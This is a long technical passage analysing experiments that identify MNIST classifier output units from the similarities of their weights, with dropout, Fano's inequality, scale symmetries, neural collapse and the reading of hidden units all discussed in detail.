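Suppose instead that the units for 4 and 7 are equally similar to the unit for 9, at 0.45 each. Swapping 4 and 7 then leaves the reference similarities unchanged. With B as the 9, both ways of assigning the other two digits have an error of 0.0525, and they would tie whatever similarities the new network had. B can still be identified, but choosing between 4 and 7 is a guess that more precise measurement would not improve. If all three reference similarities were equal, all six assignments would tie.

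Identification therefore requires each unit to have a place in the pattern of similarities that no other unit could take. Real similarities are never exactly equal, so the differences between places have to be larger than the variation between training runs.

### Results with and without dropout

For the real networks, Lässig averaged the similarity matrices of five labelled networks to make the reference. He compared each new network with it in all 10! (3,628,800) possible orderings of the output units and took the labels from the ordering that fitted best. He correctly identified 100% of the output units in networks trained with dropout, 38% in networks trained without it, and about 10% in untrained networks, which is the rate expected by chance.

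These figures come from ten networks in each condition, and a method that fails fairly often could still succeed completely on all ten. If the true success rate were 74%, ten complete successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty, so the 95% lower bound on the rate is only about 74%.

The 38% average for ordinary training is less certain. The standard deviation across the ten networks was 0.44, close to the maximum possible for accuracies with this average. Matching must therefore have labelled almost all units correctly in some networks and almost none in others, rather than about four in each. The standard error is about 14 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 7% to 70%, which includes chance. The gap between dropout and ordinary training is too large to be sampling error, but ten networks are too few to show that ordinary training leaves any recoverable class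 information in the similarities.

Lässig's second method provides better evidence on that point. He trained another neural network, which he calls a decoder, to identify an output unit's class. Each example contained one network's ten output rows in random order, and the right answer was the digit of the first row. Each condition had 10,000 examples, ten from each of 1,000 networks, and he used 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. No network contributed to both sets, so memorising the weights of particular networks could not help the decoder in the test.

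The decoder did not learn to relate the rows to one another from the raw weights, at least in the time Lässig gave it, so he supplied the similarity matrix instead. The decoder uses transformer attention, treating each row of the matrix as one item. Lässig reports about 75% accuracy for networks trained with dropout, about 25% for those trained without it, and chance accuracy for untrained networks.

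| Method | Dropout | No dropout | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching against five labelled networks | 100% | 38% | about 10% |
| Learned decoder | about 75% | about 25% | about 10% |

The 2,000 test examples came from 200 networks, so 25% is well above chance. Ordinary training leaves a weak trace of the digits in the similarities.

The decoder was less accurate than matching on both kinds of trained network, probably in part because of its design. It ignores the order of the rows, but each shuffle also reorders the entries within every row. The decoder had to learn from examples that the order of the entries doesn't matter, whereas matching searches through all the orders. Lässig also chose the decoder's settings more or less arbitrarily and did not tune them.

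The versions of the paper differ in how they credit the two methods. The early draft contains only the decoder. The abstract of the first public version, which Lässig submitted on 10 December 2025, attributes the 100% and the 38% to "both learned decoders and direct geometric matching". The revised abstract attributes them to relational structure alone, without naming a method, and adds that chance is 10%. The revised version's discussion section describes both figures as matching accuracies. The 100% is therefore best credited to an exhaustive search with labelled references, not to a trained decoder.

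### Fewer units

Lässig also varied the number of output units from two to ten. With two, accuracy was necessarily at chance, because there is only one similarity between the units and both stand in the same relation to it. With ten, accuracy was 73.6%, or 7.36 times chance, which agrees with the decoder's result on dropout networks. Lässig concludes that more complex relational structures leave fewer possible interpretations.

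The conclusion is plausible, since each added unit gives every existing unit one more similarity that can help identify it. But reporting accuracy as a multiple of chance exaggerates the trend, because the highest possible multiple rises with the number of units. Perfect accuracy would be twice chance with two units and ten times chance with ten. With more units, there are also more pairs that could have nearly the same place in the pattern, as 4 and 7 did in the modified example, so adding a class may not make the existing ones easier to identify.

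### Measuring ambiguity in bits

Accuracy depends on how many labels there are to choose from, whereas Lässig meant his measure of ambiguity to apply to any representation. Formally, it is the conditional entropy of the interpretation I given the representation R:

H(I|R) = −Σ p(r) Σ p(i|r) log₂ p(i|r)

Here p(r) is the probability of a representation r, and p(i|r) is the probability that its interpretation is i. The inner sum measures the uncertainty about the interpretation of one representation, and the outer sum averages this over all representations. Ambiguity is zero if every representation has only one possible interpretation. If the weights gave no information about which of ten equally likely digits a unit stands for, ambiguity would be log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

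In the three-digit example with the tie, the unit for 9 has no ambiguity, and the units for 4 and 7 have one bit each because each has two equally likely answers. The average ambiguity is 0.67 bits, compared with log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for complete ignorance. Lässig's ambiguity reduction score is the share of the maximum uncertainty that has been removed, and here it is 1 − 0.67/1.58, or 0.58.

For trained networks nobody knows the probabilities in the formula, but a known error rate puts a limit on the result. Fano's inequality, a theorem from the early 1950s, states that if a method chooses among n labels and is wrong with probability e, then

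H(I|R) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(n − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The second is the most uncertainty there can be about which other label is correct when the answer is wrong.

The unrounded accuracy for networks trained without dropout is 38.3%, so e is 0.617. Then h(e) is 0.96 bits, the second term is 0.617 × 3.17 = 1.96 bits, and ambiguity is at most 2.92 bits. The score is therefore at least 1 − 2.92/3.32 = 0.122, so an accuracy nearly four times chance guarantees that only about an eighth of the uncertainty is removed. An accuracy of 100% gives an ambiguity bound of zero bits and a score of 1, but using the 95% lower bound on that accuracy, 74%, guarantees a score of only about 0.5.

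Fano's inequality gives an upper limit on ambiguity, and the true value can be much lower. In the example with the tie, a guesser is right two times in three, which gives a limit of 1.25 bits, but the actual ambiguity is 0.67 bits. The limit is calculated as if errors were spread evenly over all the wrong labels, but in the example only 4 and 7 can be confused. Errors in real digit networks may also be concentrated on a few pairs of digits.

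The score also depends on the method. For networks trained with dropout, the decoder's 75% guarantees a score of only 0.52, while matching achieved 1 with the same kind of information. The similarity matrix also leaves out the lengths of the rows, the biases and all the earlier layers. A method that used them might score higher, so the 0.122 for ordinary networks does not mean that their weights are 88% ambiguous. Lässig's claim that classification accuracy and ambiguity can vary independently holds for the similarities in the last layer, but he has not tested it for the network as a whole.

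### Digits or clothes

Both methods use the knowledge that the ten units stand for the ten digits. Lässig acknowledges that he therefore measured H(I|R,C), where C is the context, and not H(I|R). The difference is large because choosing among ten digits takes 3.32 bits, while a unit in a network of unknown origin could stand for practically anything.

To test whether the context can also be inferred, Lässig trained decoders to distinguish networks trained on MNIST from networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, also in ten classes. Accuracy was 99.8% with dropout and 84.3% without, where chance is 50%. He takes this as a sign that the distinction between interpretation and context is partly artificial, and suggests that a universal decoder, trained on many kinds of network, might infer the context from structure as well.

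The result shows that the two datasets leave different patterns of similarities in the last layer. It supports the larger hope only weakly, because choosing between two known datasets gives at most one bit of information. A decoder trained on these two would wrongly classify a traffic-sign network as one or the other. With more candidate datasets, it also becomes more likely that two of them produce patterns too similar to tell apart.

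Ten output units have a ten-by-ten similarity matrix regardless of how many hidden units lie below them, so it is easy to test a decoder on networks whose architecture differs from those in its training examples. Lässig also found that decoders still worked on such networks. The pattern of similarities therefore does not depend on one exact architecture, though it could still depend on other choices, such as the length of training.

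### Where a pixel is

In a related experiment, Lässig tested whether a decoder could work out where each pixel belongs in the image from the outgoing weights of shuffled input units.

Lässig's decoder could predict position fairly well. Its R², the share of the variation in position that its predictions account for, reached 0.844 for networks trained without dropout and was 0.695 for those trained with it. If R² weights all pixels and both directions equally, these values correspond to typical errors of about 3.2 and 4.5 pixels in each direction on the 28-by-28-pixel image.

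After training, neighbouring pixels have more similar rows of outgoing weights than distant pixels do, probably because of how backpropagation changes weights. Each change to the weight from a pixel to a hidden unit is proportional to the pixel's brightness. Neighbouring pixels are usually bright or dark together, so their weights change in similar ways. The similarities between rows therefore roughly show which pixels are close together.

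Dropout has the opposite effect here from its effect on output units. Lässig does not explain the reversal, remarking only that different layers may be subject to different dynamics. The reversal shows that dropout does not make a network's units easier to identify in general, so why it helps with output units needs a separate explanation.

### The same answers with different similarities

Matching depends on more than what the network computes. Rescaling a hidden unit and shifting all the output rows by one vector are symmetries of the network, so they preserve what it computes, but they change the similarities. Reordering the hidden units does not. This follows from arithmetic and is not a finding of Lässig's.

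In a last layer with two hidden units, the output units' weights might be (2, 1) for 9, (1, 0) for 4 and (0, 1) for 7. The cosine similarity to 9 is then 0.89 for 4 and 0.45 for 7. If the first hidden unit's activation is multiplied by 4 and its outgoing weights are divided by 4, the weights become (0.5, 1), (0.25, 0) and (0, 1), and the similarity to 9 becomes 0.45 for 4 and 0.89 for 7. An investigator who used these similarities to match the rescaled network to the original would label the 4 as a 7 and the 7 as a 4, although the two networks classify every image identically.

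Adding the vector (10, 10) to all three original rows does not change the softmax output, but it raises all three similarities above 0.99. This nearly erases the differences that matching depends on.

The problem with scale is known from recommender systems, which represent each film or product by a list of learned numbers, called an embedding. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models whose predictions depend on two tables of numbers, A and B, only through the product ABᵀ. Multiplying the columns of A by arbitrary factors and dividing the columns of B by the same factors leaves all predictions unchanged but alters the cosine similarities between items. In an extreme case of their model, one permissible choice of factors makes every item completely dissimilar from every other. In their simulation of 20,000 users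 and 1,000 items in five clusters, moderate choices of scale produced very different similarities while the predictions stayed the same.

Whether this freedom survives training depends on how training penalizes the weights. Steck and colleagues show that a penalty on the product of the two tables leaves the scale undetermined, while separate penalties on each table, similar to weight decay, fix the similarities uniquely. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, a reply from February 2026, argues that the fault therefore lies with training objectives that leave angles unconstrained, not with cosine similarity, and recommends keeping embeddings at length one during training. The two papers disagree less than the reply's title suggests, since Steck and colleagues also write that "the underlying reason is not cosine similarity itself".

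Lässig's list of training settings includes no weight decay, which would fix the scale of each hidden unit. Dropout does not fix it either, because switching off a unit removes the same contribution to the next layer whether the unit has large values and small outgoing weights or the reverse. The scale must therefore come from the unit's random starting weights and the course of training. The vector that all output rows share has a similar origin. In plain gradient descent, the changes an image causes in the ten output rows add up to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the label each sum to 1. The average row therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training.

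Matching still succeeded on all ten dropout networks, so Lässig's training recipe must have kept these arbitrary quantities steady enough, or small enough, not to disturb the pattern. His result is about networks trained with that recipe, and it would not carry over to a network that someone rescaled afterwards, even though rescaling would not change the network's behaviour.

An investigator could remove both sources of variation before matching. Subtracting the average output row from each of the ten rows cancels any shared vector. To remove differences in scale, the investigator can work through the hidden layers from the input side, rescaling each unit's incoming weights and bias to a combined length of 1 and compensating in its outgoing weights. Networks that differ only in these ways then have the same similarities. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*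 (2026) recommends, in general, quantities that do not depend on the choice of coordinates. If the correction raised the 38% accuracy without dropout, part of the apparent ambiguity would have been noise from scales and shared vectors that do not affect what the network computes.

### What longer training might do

Two epochs is very short, and longer training could destroy the pattern. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers long after they had stopped making errors on the training images. They used three network designs and seven datasets, including MNIST, and trained most of the networks for 350 epochs. As training went on, the output rows approached equal lengths and the angles between them approached equal size. For C classes, the cosine of each angle tends to −1/(C − 1), which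 gives the widest spacing that C equally spaced directions can have.

For ten digits, the similarity is −1/9, or about −0.11, for every pair, making this the ten-unit version of the example in which all the similarities were equal. All 3,628,800 orderings would fit the reference equally well, and accuracy in identifying the units' classes would fall to 10%. The network would still classify digits at least as well as before, since Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images improved during this phase.

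Real networks only approach this limit, and their small departures from equal angles might still follow the resemblances between digits. Matching only requires these departures to be larger than the variation between runs. Papyan and colleagues also used much deeper networks than Lässig, and trained them with weight decay and without dropout. Repeating the matching experiment after 2, 20 and 200 epochs, with and without dropout, would show how much the result depends on stopping early.

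An output unit would still have a meaning even under full collapse. The unit for 7 would still respond to 7s, and anyone could find it by running a few images of 7s through the network, although the relations among the last layer's rows would no longer identify it. Failing to match a unit to its class from the weights alone is therefore weak evidence that the unit's role is indeterminate.

### Labels from other networks

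Matching recovers one network's labels using five other networks whose labels are known, while the decoder needs 800. Lässig therefore did not show that labels can be recovered in the strict sense, from the weights and without any labels. Whether reference networks count as the outside reader he wanted to do without is a separate question. He did show directly that dropout networks trained from different random starts arrive at nearly the same pattern of similarities. As further evidence that this pattern is repeatable, he found that decoders did better under training conditions where networks from different starts agreed more often on which output units were each other's nearest neighbours.

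Every network has exactly one output unit for each digit, so each output unit is certain to have a match in another network, but a hidden unit may not have one. The 50 units of a second hidden layer also have a similarity matrix, and one could search for the ordering that best fits another network's matrix, although 50! orderings are too many to try them all. But the best ordering would pair every unit with a partner even if the two networks had learned different features, as the small XOR networks did, and there would be no list of correct answers to identify the false pairs. A high score on output units therefore does not predict how well the same procedure would work on the hidden layer below.

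## What dropout training does to the roles of units

Many different settings of the weights classify digits equally well, so accuracy alone does not determine which of them training reaches. Lässig could identify every output unit in his dropout networks but far fewer in networks trained without dropout, although both kinds were about equally accurate. For one network of each kind, he also measured how well every possible ordering of the output units fitted the reference. The correct ordering fitted clearly better than all the others in the dropout network, but many wrong orderings fitted almost as well as the correct one in the network trained without dropout. One plausible cause is that dropout changes how each output unit spreads its weight over the hidden layer.

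### The cost of relying on one unit

At each training step, dropout switches off each unit with probability p and divides the values of the remaining units by 1 − p, which keeps the average input to the next layer the same. After training, all units stay on.

The effect on the weights is easiest to derive for a linear output unit, a squared loss and dropout only in the layer just below the output. Leaving the bias aside, let y = Σ wⱼhⱼ be the output without dropout, and t the target. Under dropout, the contribution wⱼhⱼ becomes wⱼhⱼ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and zero otherwise. Its average is still wⱼhⱼ, and its variance is

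(1 − p) · (wⱼhⱼ)²/(1 − p)² − (wⱼhⱼ)² = (p/(1 − p)) · wⱼ²hⱼ²

Units drop out independently, so their variances add up. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average output plus the variance. Writing ŷ for the output under dropout, this gives

E[(ŷ − t)²] = (y − t)² + (p/(1 − p)) · Σ wⱼ²hⱼ²

The last term is dropout's penalty. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, derive the same term, though they write p for the share of units kept and halve the loss.

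Lässig dropped 20% of hidden units, which makes the factor p/(1 − p) equal to 0.25. If two hidden units both have the value 1 and the output should also be 1, putting a weight of 1 on one unit and 0 on the other gives a penalty of 0.25. Putting half on each gives 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.125, and sharing the weight equally among ten identical units would give 0.025. Without dropout, all these arrangements produce the same output.

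Dropout heavily penalises copies that work against each other. The two loop detectors with outgoing weights of +5 and −4, from the earlier discussion of spare units, would incur a penalty of 10.25 whenever a loop is present, which is 41 times the penalty for the single detector they replaced. Weight decay also penalises this pair, but it does not favour two half-strength copies over one full-strength unit. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2017) points out that, in networks with one hidden layer, part of a unit's contribution can move to another unit without changing the weight-decay penalty. Spreading weight over copies is therefore a specific effect of dropout.

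### From squared loss to softmax

The digit network has a softmax output, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right digit. For this loss the penalty has no exact formula as simple as the one above. If the noise is small, a second-order expansion gives, for one image and dropout in the last hidden layer,

penalty ≈ (p / (2(1 − p))) · Σⱼ hⱼ² · Σₖ﹤ₗ qₖqₗ(wₖⱼ − wₗⱼ)²

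Here qₖ is the predicted probability of digit k, and wₖⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to the output unit for k. The inner sum runs over all pairs of digits. Adding the same amount to all ten of a hidden unit's weights leaves the penalty unchanged, just as it leaves the softmax output unchanged. The penalty comes from differences between the weights of digits that both have an appreciable probability, so it nearly vanishes when one digit has almost all the probability.

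Helmbold and Long warn that such quadratic approximations can mislead even in single-layer networks. Applying dropout to both hidden layers, as Lässig did, adds a further complication because noise from the first layer passes through the ReLU functions of the second. Helmbold and Long show how much this can matter using a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and every weight set to 1. The inputs are 1 and −1, and the target is 8. Without dropout, the inputs cancel, so the output is 0 and the squared error is 64. If inputs and hidden units each drop out half the time, the −1 sometimes disappears while the 1 remains, and the output can rise to 4 or 8. This lowers the average squared error to 54, so the dropout penalty is negative, which the formula for a linear output does not allow.

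### Why similar digits might get similar weights

An invented example shows how spreading could make the output units easier to identify. Suppose hidden units a and b always have the same value and detect a vertical stroke found in both 4s and 9s. Unit c detects a feature found only in 4s, and unit d detects one found only in 9s. The table gives three ways to set the weights.

| Arrangement | Weights of 4 on a, b, c, d | Weights of 9 on a, b, c, d | Cosine similarity |
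|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit relies on a different copy | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both rely on the same copy | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Both spread their weight | ½, ½, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0, 1 | 0.33 |

All three networks compute the same outputs. Under ordinary training, the random start could lead to either of the first two arrangements or to something in between, so the similarity of 4 and 9 would vary from run to run. Dropout gives the third arrangement the lowest expected loss, so every run would tend towards a similarity of 0.33. That value lies between the other two, but it would help matching because it would be nearly the same in every run.

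The softmax approximation suggests a second way dropout could affect units' roles. The penalty on a difference between two digits' weights is proportional to qₖqₗ, which is largest for digits that the network confuses. Dropout would then pull the weights for 4 and 9 together more strongly than those for 0 and 1. These confusions would be similar in every run because they depend mostly on the digits' shapes.

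Both routes are hypotheses, and so is Lässig's own explanation. He suggests that dropout "plausibly" gives similar classes similar incoming weights because the classes have to share features, but he did not test this.

The penalty is less likely to explain what dropout does in very wide networks than in narrow ones. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) analysed networks with one hidden layer and a squared loss as the layer becomes infinitely wide. The penalty survives in this limit only if the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/width, which they consider impractically slow. At larger learning rates, dropout becomes equivalent to computing the weight changes with all units on and then applying them to a random subset of units. The worked example gives some intuition for why the penalty fades, because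 sharing a contribution among k copies incurs a penalty of 0.25/k, which is very small when k is large. The penalty may well matter in Lässig's networks, since a layer of 50 units is far from infinitely wide and he used a different optimiser.

### Many units, few directions

If dropout spreads weight over copies, hidden layers trained with it should contain more copies. Zhang and Xu report a similar effect they call condensation, in which the incoming weights of many hidden units line up in a few directions.

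They explain it with two ReLU units that together must fit two data points produced by a single unit. Let o₁ and o₂ list the two units' contributions at these points, and let o* list the targets. Any pair with o₁ + o₂ = o* fits the data, but the penalty is proportional to ‖o₁‖² + ‖o₂‖², which is smallest when o₁ and o₂ are each half of o*. The incoming weights of both units must then point in the same direction as those of the unit that produced the data.

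Zhang and Xu fitted a few points on a curve with tanh networks of 1,000 hidden units, using starting weights from which ordinary training hardly changes the units' directions. With dropout, the units whose weights did not shrink to zero gathered in several separate directions. Training on batches of two examples, another source of noise, did not have this effect. Zhang and Xu also trained a network without dropout until its error was small, then added either dropout or the penalty itself. Both produced condensation, which is good evidence that the penalty was responsible.

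They also tested the penalty on digits, using 1,000 MNIST images and a deliberately small learning rate. On new images, networks trained with the penalty instead of dropout were about as accurate as dropout networks, at over 88%, while networks with neither reached 79%. In a larger image classifier, ResNet-18, Zhang and Xu counted how many directions are needed for every unit's incoming weights to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with one of them. Dropout tended to lower this number relative to the number of units. Condensation does not occur in some cases, such as when the training set has only one data point.

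A condensed layer has fewer different roles to interpret, and several units share each one. But units that share a direction may still respond to several unrelated things, so condensation alone does not give each unit a single meaning.

### Single-purpose units

Jeffrey Bowers had defended single-unit codes in the brain. He and two colleagues looked for them in artificial networks in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018). They trained networks with one hidden layer to sort 500 strings of 500 binary digits into ten classes. Strings in the same class had ones in the same block of 50 positions and random digits elsewhere, and each class had a different block. The target for each class was a pattern of 25 ones across 50 output units. They counted a hidden unit as a local code if its values for all members of one class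 were more than 0.05 above, or all more than 0.05 below, its values for every other string. All the networks classified every string correctly.

| Dropout rate | Networks trained | Mean number of local codes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.44 | 4.55 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.13 | 4.19 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.65 | 4.96 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.54 | 8.05 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.80 | 24.53 |

Gale and colleagues conclude that local codes increase with dropout. This is true of high dropout rates, which people rarely use because they slow training. At 20%, the rate in Lässig's experiment, there were fewer local codes than without dropout, by about six standard errors.

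The digit classifier also differs from these networks in ways that make local codes less likely. When Gale and colleagues gave each class its own output unit, as the digit network does, very few local codes remained in the hidden layer. They infer that such codes are highly unlikely in the last hidden layer of a deep classifier. Local codes also depended on the fixed block that members of a class shared, and disappeared when about 40% of it was switched off at random. Handwritten 7s have no such block, because no set of pixels is bright in all of them.

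Gale and colleagues explain the increase by arguing that 20% dropout removes a fifth of a distributed code at every step but leaves a local code intact four times out of five. This reasoning fails for a single unit under a squared loss, because occasionally losing the whole code raises the average loss more than losing a little of it each time. The argument works better if local codes are duplicated, which they also propose. An average of 74 local codes for ten classes means about seven per class, and the penalty would encourage backup copies of this kind.

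Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, reach a nearly opposite result for high dropout rates. In their setting, a fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs and a "student" network learns from the labels. The student's hidden units can therefore be compared with a known set of roles, those of the teacher's units, which is not normally possible for hidden units. Without dropout, each student unit at first overlaps equally with all the teacher's units and later specialises in one of them. For students and teachers of equal size and a small learning rate, they calculate that this specialisation happens only if dropout is below a certain rate, and that above it every student unit remains a mixture.

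The two studies differ too much for one to refute the other. Mori and Mignacco kept all outgoing weights fixed at 1, so their student could not shift weight from one unit to another, and their random inputs had no built-in blocks for a unit to detect. But together the two studies rule out the view that more dropout always produces more single-purpose units.

Mori and Mignacco also examined two student units learning the role of one teacher unit from noisy labels, with 32% dropout. Dropout made each unit match the teacher less closely, but the pair performed better because their errors were less alike and partly cancelled out. Someone who interpreted only one of the units would therefore get a less accurate picture of the role than the two give together.

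### Fewer features, or more mixing

If every feature needed five redundant copies, each with a unit to itself, a layer of 50 units could hold only ten features. A network could therefore represent fewer features or use each unit for several.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, find evidence for the first response. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. They then calculate an effective number of features, e^H, where H is the entropy of the entries' shares of the activity, calculated with natural logarithms. Four entries with equal shares count as four features. Dropout systematically lowered this number, and they suggest that dropout acts as a limit on capacity.

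They contrast their result with the work of Marshall and Kirchner, who argued in 2024 that noise such as dropout can produce polysemantic units through redundant encoding. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) summarises that argument as saying that spreading features over units discourages units that serve only one feature and makes the network more robust. The two findings are compatible because the effective number of features does not show how features are divided among the units. A layer could have fewer features in total while each of its units still took part in several.

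The evidence is therefore stronger for redundant copies than for single-purpose units. The penalty predicts copies, Zhang and Xu found that units align, and Gale and colleagues found several local codes per class at high dropout rates. Whether each copy also serves a single purpose seems to depend on the dropout rate, the kind of output and the data.

### Groups of units

Dropout may also organise hidden units into groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, pruned until 90% of their weights were zero. An algorithm divided each network's units into four groups. The study then calculated the share of each group's total connection weight that leads outside the group, and added up the four shares. A lower total means the groups are more separate.

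According to that early version, dropout lowered the average total from 2.00 to 1.84 on MNIST, from 1.88 to 1.73 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.06 to 1.84 on small photographs, with ten networks in each condition. Networks with the same weights in shuffled positions had totals of about 2. The paper notes that one might have expected dropout to raise the total, because it encourages units to draw on many others. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the early version, confirmed the effect on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with twelve groups and five networks per condition. Results for convolutional networks were mixed.

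Copies could explain the cleaner division into groups, since units with the same role connect strongly to the same units. But this measure uses the raw size of the weights, so rescaling hidden units can change it without changing what the network computes. Dropout does not fix those scales, so the comparison is worth repeating with all units on a standard scale. Even if the division is clean, units within a group could still respond to unrelated things.

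### Does dropout make units independent?

The best-known explanation of dropout, from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, is that it prevents co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only if certain other units are present. If this were always right, a unit trained with dropout would have to be useful by itself, which would make it easier to interpret units one at a time.

Helmbold and Long built a counterexample from a very simple task. The network has K inputs, which are either all 0 or all 1, and the output should be 0 or 1 accordingly. Positive weights are enough to solve it. But when each input drops out with probability 1/2, the sum of the remaining inputs varies from step to step. A block of K hidden units can remove most of this variation. Each unit is on if its own input is present and all earlier ones are missing. The second unit, for example, is on if input 2 is present and input 1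 is not. Exactly one unit in the block is then on, unless all the inputs are gone.

This design needs negative weights from the earlier inputs. Helmbold and Long prove that every network that minimises the expected loss under dropout has at least one negative weight if the hidden layers are wide enough and there are either two inputs or more than 18. With two inputs, networks without negative weights have an expected loss of at least 1/8, while the loss of their design approaches 1/10. They regard this use of negative weights as arguably a form of co-adaptation.

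An investigator could easily read a single role for the third unit from its weights, "input 3, but neither input 1 nor input 2", yet the order of the inputs doesn't matter to the task. The unit has this role because of the noise during training, and it is useful only alongside the other units in its block. The theorem concerns the best possible weights, not the weights that training finds, and it assumes that inputs drop out, which did not happen in Lässig's networks. But his second hidden layer received values from a first layer with dropout, so a similar arrangement could arise there.

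### Pixels, and the experiments that are missing

Dropout made Lässig's output units easier to identify but the positions of pixels harder to recover. Condensation might explain both effects. Each pixel has 50 outgoing weights, one for each unit in the first hidden layer. If those units had only ten different sets of incoming weights, apart from scale, the 50 weights would carry no more information about the pixel than ten would. The same copied units that steady the output weights would then make pixels harder to tell apart. Lässig did not measure condensation, so this too is a guess.

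Varying the dropout rate would help separate the possible causes. Lässig's matching already succeeded completely at 20%, a rate at which Gale and colleagues found no increase in local codes. If the same networks had more copies but no more single-purpose units at that rate, copies would be the better explanation. Applying dropout to one hidden layer at a time would show which layer's dropout affects the output units, and whether dropout in the first layer causes the loss of information about pixels.

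Another useful comparison would replace dropout with a penalty computed directly from the weights and activity of the last hidden layer. If matching still worked, random switching would not be necessary. Weight decay without dropout steadies the scale of hidden units but does not favour spreading, so if matching worked as well with it as with dropout, steadier scales might be enough.

With 20% dropout, each hidden unit misses about a fifth of its updates, so networks trained with and without dropout are not at the same stage after two epochs. To control for this, researchers could compare them at equal training loss as well as after equal numbers of epochs, and train them long enough to see whether the difference lasts.

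Other datasets would show whether classes that are confused more often have more similar output weights, as the softmax approximation suggests. In Fashion-MNIST, the weights for shirts and coats should be more similar than those for shirts and shoes. A more direct test would increase the confusion between 0s and 1s by labelling a small share of the 0s as 1s. The weights for 0 and 1 should then move closer together, and more so in networks trained with dropout than in those trained without it.

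## Reading a hidden unit from its incoming and outgoing weights

A hidden unit has no label, but in a small network anyone can inspect its weights directly. A full reading combines what the unit responds to, as shown by its incoming weights, with which digits it makes more probable, as shown by its outgoing weights.

### The incoming weights as an image

The easiest case is a digit-recognition network with one hidden layer, because each hidden unit connects directly to both the pixels and the digit outputs. One can draw a unit's 784 incoming weights as a 28×28 image, with positive weights in blue and negative weights in red. Ink on a blue pixel raises the unit's sum, and ink on a red pixel lowers it.

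Suppose a hidden unit's blue weights form a short upright stroke at the upper left and a bar across the middle, while its red weights fill the lower left. A 4 and many 9s have ink in both blue areas and none in the red area. A 6 covers much of the blue but also the red, and a 7 mostly misses the blue.

The image leaves out the bias, so the same image can fit both "stroke and bar" and "stroke or bar". If the stroke adds 3 to the sum and the bar adds 2, a unit with a bias of −4 turns on only when both are present, since 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. With a bias of −1, either is enough to turn it on.

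Some of the colour in the image may also be meaningless. The corners of MNIST images are always dark, and training changes a weight in proportion to its pixel's brightness. Without weight decay, the corner weights therefore keep their random starting values and can look as strong as any others. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its pixel's brightness over the training images sets the corner weights to zero, because those pixels never vary. This requires images but no labels.

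### The outgoing weights as a list of digits

The invented unit also has ten outgoing weights, one for each digit. Their mean is 1.0, which one should subtract because adding the same amount to all ten digits' scores does not change the softmax output.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
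| After subtracting the mean | −0.3 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0 | +1.0 |

The second row shows that the unit favours 4 and 9 and counts most strongly against 7, even though all the original weights are positive. With a bias of −4, the full reading is that the unit responds to an upper-left stroke joined to a middle bar, with the lower left blank, and favours 4 and 9 over 7.

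The differences between the weights show how strong these effects are. If the unit has the value 2, it multiplies the odds of 4 against 7 by exp(2 × (2.1 − 0.1)), or about 55, and the odds of 4 against 9 by only exp(2 × 0.1), or about 1.2.

The effect on a single digit's probability also depends on what the rest of the network has already worked out. Write h for the unit's value, wₖ for its weight to digit k and pₖ for that digit's current probability. A small increase in h changes the logarithm of pₖ at the rate

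wₖ − (p₀w₀ + p₁w₁ + … + p₉w₉)

Subtracting the plain mean is correct when all ten digits are equally likely. If the network is undecided between 4 and 9, the weighted mean is 2.05, and the unit has almost no effect on either. If the network is undecided between 4 and 7, the weighted mean is 1.1, and the rates are +1.0 for 4 and −1.0 for 7. The unit therefore helps most in telling 4s and 9s apart from 7s.

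An investigator can also check the two halves of the reading against each other. Most 4s and 9s contain the stroke and the bar, and most 7s do not, so the two halves are consistent. If the bias were −1, however, the bar alone would turn the unit on. Some people write a 7 with a bar through its stem, and on those 7s the unit would count against the correct answer. Other units might make up for this, but the predicted error is specific enough to test on crossed 7s.

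### What happens one layer deeper

In a network with two hidden layers, no hidden unit connects directly to both the pixels and the digits. A second-layer unit connects to the digits, but its inputs are 50 first-layer units. The usual remedy is to multiply the weights along each path from a pixel to the unit and add up the products. If wᵢ is the image formed by the incoming weights of first-layer unit i, and vᵢ is the weight from that unit to the second-layer unit, the result is Σ vᵢwᵢ, which is also an image of 784 numbers.

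This combined image would be exact if the first layer had no nonlinear function. With ReLU, the second-layer unit's sum is

s = c + Σᵢ vᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where c is its own bias. For any one image x, some first-layer units are off and contribute nothing. Adding vᵢwᵢ over only the units that are on gives an exact image for that input, but another input can turn on a different set. The sum over all 50 units is correct only for inputs that turn them all on.

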